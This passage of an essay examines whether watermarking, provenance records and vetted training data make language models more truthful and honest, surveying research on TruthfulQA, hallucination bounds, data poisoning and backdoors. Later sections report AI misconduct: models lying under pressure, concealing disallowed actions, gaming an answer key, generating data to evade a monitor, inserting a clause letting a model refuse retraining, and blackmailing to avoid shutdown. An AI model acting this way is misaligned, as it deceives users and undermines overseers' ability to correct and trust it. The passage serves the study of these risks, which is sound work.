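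If someone had changed a quarter of the words on each marked page, and the published rate applied, the detector would find only 17,000 of those pages. The machine-written share would then fall from 30% to about 29%, and the 7,000 human pages would still be gone.

The developer could also run other companies' detectors, since each company has its own key, but each added detector would wrongly flag more human pages. Ten detectors that each flag 1% of human pages would together flag almost 10% of them if their errors were independent. Stricter settings would reduce these errors but let more machine text through. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that OpenAI, when deciding that year whether to release an earlier watermark, was concerned that even a low error rate for individual texts becomes a problem across a large volume of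 them.

Most developers couldn't get the detectors anyway. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, until the technology improves. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups like these and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI approves applicants case by case. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a text watermark in 2022. He was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detector, Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*.

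A company can always use its own watermark key, so Anthropic could remove some of Claude's writing from its training data. That might be the most realistic use of watermarks as a filter. It would miss everything Claude wrote before watermarking began, as well as text from downloadable models, whose users can skip the watermarking step.

Detectors that look for typical AI phrasing don't need a key and also work on older text. Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to satisfy the law. However, a developer cleaning a training set could tolerate more mistakes than a teacher accusing a student of using AI.

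Even if the filter worked, it would remove some accurate text and keep some false text, because a watermark is evidence that a model chose many of the words, whether or not they are true. If a clinic had Claude translate the FDA's dosing notice into Spanish, the translation would carry a watermark, and the filter would delete a correct and useful document while keeping an invented dose that someone typed by hand. Watermarks are also sparse where only one word will do, so the filter would find opinion and chat more easily than dense factual text, where machine errors would do the most damage to a model's accuracy.

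Visible labels won't fill the gap. The AI Act requires them on some published text, but *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) explains that an article written entirely by a model can appear without one if a named person takes responsibility for it. In archival terms, such an article has an author, unlike most web pages.

### People who can't safely sign

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, argues in a report on C2PA and privacy that signing a file may be harmless for a government department but dangerous for a witness. Masnick quotes the report at length in an August 2026 article for the technology blog Techdirt.

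The report describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker whose distributors require C2PA software. She enters her name when she installs it, and by default the program attaches her account details to every file she exports. Later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains her name.

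She could have turned the setting off if she had known about it. Better defaults would fix her problem, but they would do less about the other risks in the report. Someone who collected many files by one photographer could work out the photographer's movements from times, places and device numbers, even if no single file revealed much. Checking a credential can leave a record of who checked it. A government could also, without any change to the standard, require journalists to register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials.

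WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and doesn't oppose marking AI content. Masnick understands that it took part in the process that produced the EU code. WITNESS objects to systems that tie a person's identity to a file without that person's informed choice.

The same choice would affect what a model reads if developers began to prefer signed text. The filmmaker would publish her written account of the confrontation unsigned, for her safety, while the company's press release would carry a valid signature. She could sign without giving her identity, but then the credential would show which program exported the file and not who wrote the account, which a developer choosing sources would want to know.

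## Does training on vetted text make a model more truthful?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and people write many false things. If most documents that mention a starting dose of zolpidem give the old figure of 10 mg, a model that has learned its data well will give that figure too. Removing the outdated documents should make the correct dose the most likely answer.

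That argument probably holds for errors that many documents repeat. It applies much less to rare facts, which a model can get wrong even if its training text contains nothing false.

### Copied falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model learns from its training text. Their benchmark, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly. They wrote 437 of these by testing drafts on OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropping any that it consistently got right. Judges found the best model truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

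Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote that mirrors reflect light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The larger models probably did worse because they had learned human text better, including its superstitions. To check whether the style of the questions was to blame, Lin and colleagues turned each one into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on those versions.

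The scoring explains some of the pattern. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The smaller models also gave less informative answers. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's answers.

TruthfulQA is good evidence that models repeat popular errors, but only indirect evidence for vetting, because it compared models of different sizes rather than models trained on vetted and unvetted text. Lin and colleagues saw more promise in fine-tuning models with some objective other than imitating web text, and didn't propose cleaner data as the main remedy.

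Developers did fine-tune their models, and it seems to have helped. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now often get the highest scores. Scores also seem to rise with size among base models, which have only been pretrained. But chat models do substantially better than base models of similar general ability. Since a chat model starts out as a base model, much of its advantage probably comes from later training rather than from cleaner pretraining data.

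### A worn-out test

TruthfulQA is no longer a very good way to compare training sets. Many developers use a multiple-choice version, in which several of the wrong options may paraphrase one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could exploit such patterns to score 79.6% without seeing the questions.

The creators responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They also argued that real models hadn't been exploiting the flaw, since nearly all scored higher with two options than with the original five or six. This is weak evidence, because choosing between two options is easier anyway.

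The new version has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six superficial features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without the question, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was by far the most useful clue, which makes sense because the test is about misconceptions, and the right answer is often that something doesn't happen.

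Namjoo and colleagues removed the worst pairs, leaving 476 of the original 790, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. They also showed that the flaw can do harm when developers train on the benchmark. They built truth detectors from several small language models and tested them on new questions whose false answers had the cautious, negative style typical of true ones. A detector built on SmolLM2-1.7B scored 42.7% after training on the full benchmark and 63.4% after training on the cleaned one.

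Some models may also have been trained on the test. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) flagged Google's gemma-7b as contaminated on TruthfulQA, meaning that the benchmark was probably in its training data. If a model trained on vetted text beat an ordinary one by a few points, the cause could therefore be its answer style, its fine-tuning or a leaked test.

### Galactica

Meta made an unusually direct attempt to replace web text with better sources. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) asked whether a large model could work with a small, curated corpus whose contents its developers understood. Of the corpus's 106 billion tokens, 83% came from scientific papers and 1% from filtered web pages. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases.

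The largest Galactica model scored 26% on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where random guessing would get roughly 20%. Meta's OPT, a larger model with Reddit as one of its main sources, scored 21%, and BLOOM, another large model, scored 19%. Taylor and colleagues noted that Galactica's score was still low and, given how carefully they had chosen its corpus, concluded that data alone doesn't explain why models struggle with these questions.

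Even the five-point lead over OPT is hard to interpret, because Galactica's corpus included example prompts for particular tasks, and Taylor and colleagues didn't separate the effect of those prompts from the effect of the scientific text. The three smallest Galactica models were trained on the same corpus, and all scored 19%.

Meta also put a demo online but took it down on 17 November 2022 after three days of criticism. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, two academics describe asking the model to explain concepts from their fields. It used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, such as by mixing up related algorithms.

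Meta's Joelle Pineau later said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), which gives no figures. Ross Taylor, who led the work, blamed the launch. He says, in remarks that Willison (2023) reproduces, that an overstretched team of eight released a base model without checks, and that journalists then asked it about things outside its domain.

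Both explanations are plausible. The episode doesn't show that scientific text is no better than web text, since no one trained an otherwise identical model on ordinary data for comparison. But it is evidence against the stronger hope that a model trained almost entirely on respectable sources will be reliable. The academics' example suggests one reason, which is that a model can mix up two algorithms even if every paper in its training data described both correctly.

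Not all of the papers were correct. The Conversation points out that published science is biased towards certainty and positive results, so a corpus of journal articles could teach a model that treatments work more often than they do, even if every article were authentic and had passed peer review.

### Auditing a corpus

Developers can't vet a training set unless they know what is in it. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that includes several people behind the Longpre paper, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in an audit published in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites often omitted or misreported licences, with omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. Most of the datasets were fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough to trace by hand.

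Pretraining datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. Hohensinner and colleagues give the example of FineWeb, a filtered web dataset of up to 15 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleeping. They also note that datasets change and older versions can disappear, so an auditor may not be able to inspect the data a model was trained on. Many leading developers also keep their sources secret for commercial reasons.

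There are now standard forms for this information. In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards for recording a dataset's source, how it was produced, and what uses are allowed. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, large companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content.

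A developer could complete either form accurately for a dataset full of errors. The forms are still useful, because if a model gives an outdated drug dose, somebody can at least check whether its data included old drug labels. They may also help expose data that an attacker has poisoned.

### Openly licensed models

Developers trying to avoid copyright problems built most of the best-documented training sets. Models trained on them partly test the effect of vetting, because someone had to check each source's origin, even if nobody checked its accuracy.

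The results are fairly encouraging for small models. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports on two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on one trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, and the other on two trillion. Overall, both outperformed models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The version trained on one trillion tokens scored 42.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, where random guessing would score 25%.

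The same team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data. Comma's dataset gave better results than both Common Corpus, an earlier openly licensed collection, and the Pile, an older unlicensed one. It nearly matched OSCAR, a dataset of web pages. Common Corpus averaged 37.6% over seven tests, below the Pile's 39.6%, so an open licence did not guarantee better results.

This comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than Galactica was, but it tells us little about factual accuracy. On MMLU, the Common Corpus model scored 27.0% and the Pile model 27.8%, both barely above chance. Models that small hardly learn enough for the test to distinguish good sources from bad ones. Several of the other tests measure common sense, such as how to carry out a household task.

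*Anchored Decoding* (2026) extends the approach with TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on permissively licensed text from the Common Pile. TinyComma did better on standard language tests than the other open models of its size. The paper attributes this to the model's high-quality data, which may be right, but other differences in training could also have contributed.

At a much larger scale, Swiss universities trained Apertus on documented public data, excluding websites whose owners had opted out. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter chat model scored 69.6% on MMLU and 61.2% on TruthfulQA, and describes the models' results as solid, particularly against other fully open models. The scores show that a developer can document its data and still build a competent model. They don't isolate the effect of the data, because Apertus also had post-training. Its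 TruthfulQA score isn't comparable with Galactica's 26%.

A licence check, like MixtureVitae's allowlist, doesn't test whether a text is true. If a blogger puts a Creative Commons licence on an essay claiming that the earth is flat, the essay is eligible for an openly licensed corpus, while a current medical textbook normally isn't. Openly licensed collections probably do well because they contain many research papers, government documents and encyclopedia articles. A developer who wanted that kind of text could select it directly.

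### Labelling sources

A developer could also keep the doubtful documents and label them by source. The usual method is to put the web address or domain name in front of every training document. The model then learns to predict text given its source, so it can learn that medical information on a health agency's site differs from that on a joke site.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of this with invented biographies. They measured how many facts a model could store when seven-eighths of its training text was junk, in this case biographies of people who rarely came up again. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk reduced its storage of useful facts about twentyfold. Adding the same marker, similar to a domain name, to the start of every useful document improved storage roughly tenfold. The model wasn't told that the marker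 meant quality, but it learned that documents with the marker contained facts worth storing, because those facts kept recurring.

That mechanism favors repeated claims, whether or not they are true. If a network of websites kept repeating the same false cancer cure, the sites' domain names would also predict repeated claims.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tried labels on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test performance of an ordinary one with 33% less data.

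The labels also gave users some control. Putting "wikipedia.org" in front of a prompt made harmful output less likely, and an invented address, "factquizmaster.com", improved answers to common-knowledge questions. The model had never seen a site with that name, so it must have been responding to the words in it. This is also a risk, because anyone could register a trustworthy-sounding domain.

Adding web addresses to training documents worked about as well when the addresses were replaced with meaningless codes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing which documents belong together rather than from identifying respected names. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels had no clear benefit. The addresses improved test results only when the prompts were longer.

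These experiments mainly measure how efficiently a model learns, and a more efficient learner could also pick up the errors in its data more efficiently. Labelling doubtful sources still has a clear advantage over deleting them, because the model can learn what they claim. A chatbot that has never read a popular myth about sleeping pills may not recognise it when a patient mentions it.

### Errors from error-free data

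Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would make false statements even if everything it trained on were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved a similar result for a simpler case, with no prompts and no option of answering "I don't know".

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind, such as claims about people's birthdays. Call the set of valid statements V and the set of errors E, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the quiz if we count it as accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues show that

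err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, and err_quiz is the share of quiz items it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

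The proof covers both kinds of mistake on the quiz. If the model accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it will sometimes generate the error. If it rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text and is well calibrated, about 10% of its output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for only a small part of that output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest are errors.

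A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A perfectly calibrated model that got 10% of the quiz wrong would therefore answer wrongly at least 2 × 10% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of the time.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are arbitrary, in that knowing a thousand of them doesn't help anyone work out the next. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

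err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose an archive contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, copied from civil registers without error, and 200 million of the people appear only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. Subtracting the next two terms in the bound, 0.0055 and 0.0050, shows that a perfectly calibrated model trained on the archive would get at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable algorithm can come close to the bound, with an error rate of at most about 20.0% in this example.

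The guaranteed minimum depends on the size of the archive. With ten million statements and the same singleton rate, it falls to 15.3%. With 10,000 statements, it disappears because the correction for sample size is larger than the singleton rate.

The share of people who appear only once in the archive gives an estimate of how many questions will be about people missing from it. The estimate uses a method Alan Turing devised for working out what a sample has missed. If 20% of the sample consists of things that came up only once, then about 20% of the next items will probably be things that haven't come up at all. A calibrated base model tends to answer questions about the missing people with a plausible date, which leads to errors.

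Vetting could make this problem worse. If somebody's birthday appears in a civil register and on a personal blog, deleting the blog leaves only one mention, which makes the birthday a singleton. A narrow corpus that repeats a few well-known facts could instead have a low singleton rate, but the bound covers questions like those in the training data, so it would be of little use for predicting the model's accuracy on other questions.

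The zolpidem dose, by contrast, appears in a great many documents, so the singleton bound hardly applies to it. A model that answers "10 mg" is probably copying outdated text, which better sources should help prevent. Kalai and colleagues accept that models repeat errors from their data ("garbage in, garbage out"), and they expect real training sets to produce more errors than their bound requires.

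### Replies and later results

The theorem applies only to well-calibrated models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of human text, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants correct answers. In related work they cite, other theorists find that a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

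Miao and Kearns tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using simple statistical models of text and larger language models that learned from examples in the prompt. Hallucination rose with the share of facts seen only once, as predicted. Repeating some of the training examples reduced hallucination and made the model less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers may remove too many duplicates from training data. Developers remove them to save computing power and stop models memorising text, so repeating selected factual documents would make more sense than keeping all duplicates.

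Adding correct facts late in training can make a model hallucinate more. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman's team found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on new information could reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. If a hospital fine-tuned a chatbot on its own vetted guidelines, the chatbot might therefore answer more questions about them correctly but make up more answers to other questions.

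### Tests that reward guessing

Fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most benchmarks penalise this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

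Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 with certainty and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others. One always guesses and the other abstains when unsure:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The guessing model would lead an ordinary leaderboard despite making 28 false statements. Training both models on vetted text wouldn't change the incentive to guess, although it might let them answer more questions with certainty.

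Kalai and colleagues want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. Some testers have introduced penalties. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, launched a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. This matches a threshold of 50%, so a model still raises its expected score by answering when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold may be fine for trivia, but a patient asking about a dose would presumably want a much higher one.

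## Does controlling the origin of training data make a model more honest?

A model that has learned the correct dose of zolpidem can still write the wrong one, as in the example of the distributor with a warehouse full of old tablets. Accurate training data can correct what a model represents as true, but whether the model reports it depends on how the model tends to behave. Training data affects that behavior too, often in ways that people reading the data don't foresee.

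### Lying about known facts

MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its statements under pressure, still provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can be accurate without being honest. Ren and colleagues report that, across its roughly 1,500 scenarios, none of the leading models they compared in early 2025 was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Lying ranged from 26.6% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. In the remaining cases, the models evaded the question or had no consistent belief, neither of which MASK counts as lying.

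Ren and colleagues tried to separate lies from mistakes. They avoided prompts with phrases like "new evidence suggests", which might change a model's belief rather than pressure it to contradict that belief. After GPT-4o had answered, they also removed the pressure and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. The automated judge that scores the answers matched human labels on 86.4% of a sample, so perhaps one verdict in seven is wrong. That error rate makes small differences between models hard to trust, but it can't explain lying rates of 40% or 60%.

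Provenance control is meant to give a model the right facts, and one kind of scenario comes close to this. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises it as one where the developer's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. The model doesn't have to remember anything, and nobody has to infer what it believes. Yet Ren and colleagues found no kind of scenario with an unusually large share of honest answers, averaged across models, so having the facts at hand evidently didn't make the models much more honest.

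Ren and colleagues think honesty depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on abilities acquired in pretraining. Two small experiments fit this view. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 12.2%, and adjusting the internal activity of a 13-billion-parameter version raised its score by 13.1%. Neither change taught the models new facts, and both models still lied in many scenarios.

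Models have become far more capable since then, but some still deceive people. Lindsey (2026), writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Qureshi describes a subtler case in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. This may not be lying in the MASK sense, because the model might have no stable estimate to contradict. Still, Claude gave a slanted estimate to a user who wanted an objective one, and didn't disclose the slant. It's hard to see how a developer could have prevented this by removing inaccurate documents from the training data.

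### Narrow training, broad misconduct

A small amount of bad data can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code, and the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that some answers encouraged users to harm themselves and others said AI should enslave humans. It also reports that the experts Betley's team surveyed before publishing had not expected such results.

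Wang and colleagues found the effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The misconduct is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varies across test questions, so a developer who tried only a few might miss it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) shows that adding an extra term to the training objective can produce a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well. Without that term, training tends to produce a generally misaligned model, because general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more robust to small disturbances.

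Cheating can spread in the same way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during an Anthropic experiment. The model then tried to sabotage the work when Anthropic used it for safety research in a real codebase.

Checking where the code came from would be a poor defence against this. A security expert could have spotted the holes in Betley's examples by reading them, whereas reputable programmers publish vulnerable code all the time, usually by accident. (Whether accidental flaws do the same damage as deliberate ones is less clear.)

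A mistake in a trusted source can also reward dishonesty directly. In reinforcement learning, a program often compares the model's answer with an official answer key. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) discusses a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 recognised during training that a published answer was wrong. It suspected that the key contained the same wrong answer, and reasoned that answering honestly would therefore score worse. This is a forum post about one case, but the same incentive would exist wherever a key has errors and the model can guess them, even if the key came from a respected textbook and had a perfectly documented history. Better-checked facts should help honesty here at least, because a model can't score higher by repeating a key's errors if the key has none.

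### When reading the data isn't enough

Some data changes a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader could object to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, even replying "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

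Researchers disagree about how general this subliminal learning is. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so their result doesn't show whether the effect depends on LoRA. They also found that teacher and student must start from the same weights, so the danger is mostly to developers who train a model on text from a closely related model, which is convenient and common.

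Related problems occur with ordinary text. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite experiments in which a student model inherited political censorship and a tendency to blackmail from its teacher, even after researchers had filtered out the documents that obviously displayed those traits. The paper also presents a statistical method that identified a planted trait in a test dataset, so better analysis may find some traits that people miss when they read the data.

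Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested screening more aggressively by asking Claude to produce training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided, Anthropic has other defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. But the result makes it hard to argue that a dataset is safe because a monitor found nothing wrong with it.

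This is probably the best argument for provenance control over training data. If training on a list of numbers can give a model a preference, a developer won't find that preference by reading the numbers, but might exclude the list after learning which model wrote it. Likewise, a developer could reject a story because it came from an anonymous account, without working out what it would teach the model.

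The record of origin would have to be detailed, though. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had the small model Qwen3-8B write number lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and other lists without that instruction. Every list consisted of digits, and the instruction appeared nowhere in the output. A label naming Qwen3-8B as the author would be true of both sets, yet only one set could teach a student model to answer in German. A basic Content Credential, which may record only that a certain program made the file, would omit the instruction, but the fuller paradata that archivists want for AI processing might include it.

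Even a complete provenance record doesn't help when data from a reputable source has an unexpected effect on a model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on names of American birds from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, as Clarke and colleagues relate. The names are authentic and were correct when Audubon, a famous naturalist, published them. In the same study, Betley's team found that individually innocuous biographical facts could together make a model broadly misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues note. Neither an archivist nor a fact-checker would have had a reason to reject any of this material.

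### Producers who deserve trust until they don't

A trusted producer can also be hacked. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. If the attacker changes a dataset before its publisher signs it, the signature will still be valid.

The producer may not do what the developer asked. In a short forum post in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction by humans even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause saying that a model may refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, and Lundqvist discovered the clause only after looking into why. He calls his experience highly anecdotal,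 but it's a useful example because the documents' provenance was fully known. Lundqvist had commissioned them himself and knew which model had written them and when.

### Poisoned data

Provenance control should protect better against strangers, who need a way to get their text into the training set. Data poisoning means planting material in that set to change how a model behaves. The planted behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular cue and so stays hidden in ordinary tests.

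In 2025, researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make very large training sets safer. In a collection the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion filtered web documents, 250 would be about one in 39 million.

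If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a check on origins has to be nearly perfect. If someone plants 25,000 documents and the check removes 99% of them, the remaining 250 could still be enough. But the finding may not hold for every kind of attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a fine-tuning experiment in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. The proportion mattered in that experiment, so a check that removed 99% of the poisoned examples would presumably have weakened the attack a great deal.

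Larger models seem to be more vulnerable to poisoned data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found this in fine-tuning tests on 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes a similar result from researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, who poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models. After further training on clean data, an agent built on the largest model still produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts in 92.7% of tests. If all the tests were equally hard and the attempts independent, that would correspond to about 8% of single attempts. Even so, vetting only the later, smaller datasets wouldn't have removed the problem.

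Clean later training can even strengthen a planted behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of cases after fine-tuning. Ordinary, untampered reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training, because the behaviour happened to earn rewards. Zhang also found that the attack could leave lasting biases such as brand preferences, which are closer to dishonesty than a malicious command is. AI auditors were almost useless at detecting the attack, and only 4.5% of what they flagged was genuine.

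Other attacks make a model mistaken rather than dishonest. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. Provenance control is well suited to preventing this kind of poisoning, since medical journals and regulators' websites restrict who can publish on them. A public encyclopedia is a harder case because it is widely respected but open to editing by strangers.

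A source can also change after somebody has checked it. Some datasets, particularly of images, are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that a stranger could take control of the material at some of those addresses after the curators had compiled the list. Even if the curators had described the origin correctly, a developer could then receive something else. Publishing a hash with each address would expose the change, but it would also flag harmless edits.

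Clarke and colleagues found a problem that origin checks are badly placed to catch. They trained models on poisoned examples that did little harm by themselves, then repeated the training with clean examples of the same kind mixed in. Adding clean data should have diluted the poison. In several experiments it strengthened the poison instead, but only when the cue was present:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured when the cue was present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
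| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists from a model told to answer in German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a test | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits with wrong labels | Other digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Their explanation is that the model needs contrasting examples to link the unwanted trait to the cue. When every example has both, the data leaves unclear whether the trait belongs with the cue or with the task in general. Clean examples of the same task without the cue remove that ambiguity, and the model learns to show the trait when the cue appears. Unrelated clean data had no such effect by itself. The models were small and the datasets artificial, so nobody knows how often this happens in commercial training.

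If it does happen, auditing each source separately isn't enough, because two datasets that each pass could form a backdoor together. Labelling documents with their web addresses might also have a drawback. A label that appears on every document from one poisoned source, and on nothing else, could itself trigger the bad behaviour. This would keep the behaviour out of most conversations, but it would also make testers less likely to find it.

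### Documents chosen to improve conduct

If training data can make a model behave worse, developers should also be able to choose data that makes it behave better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They suspected that the models' safety training hadn't covered situations like this, and that the models relied instead on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters, much of it from science fiction.

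The most obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Another dataset did as well or better with far less text. In its conversations, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice.

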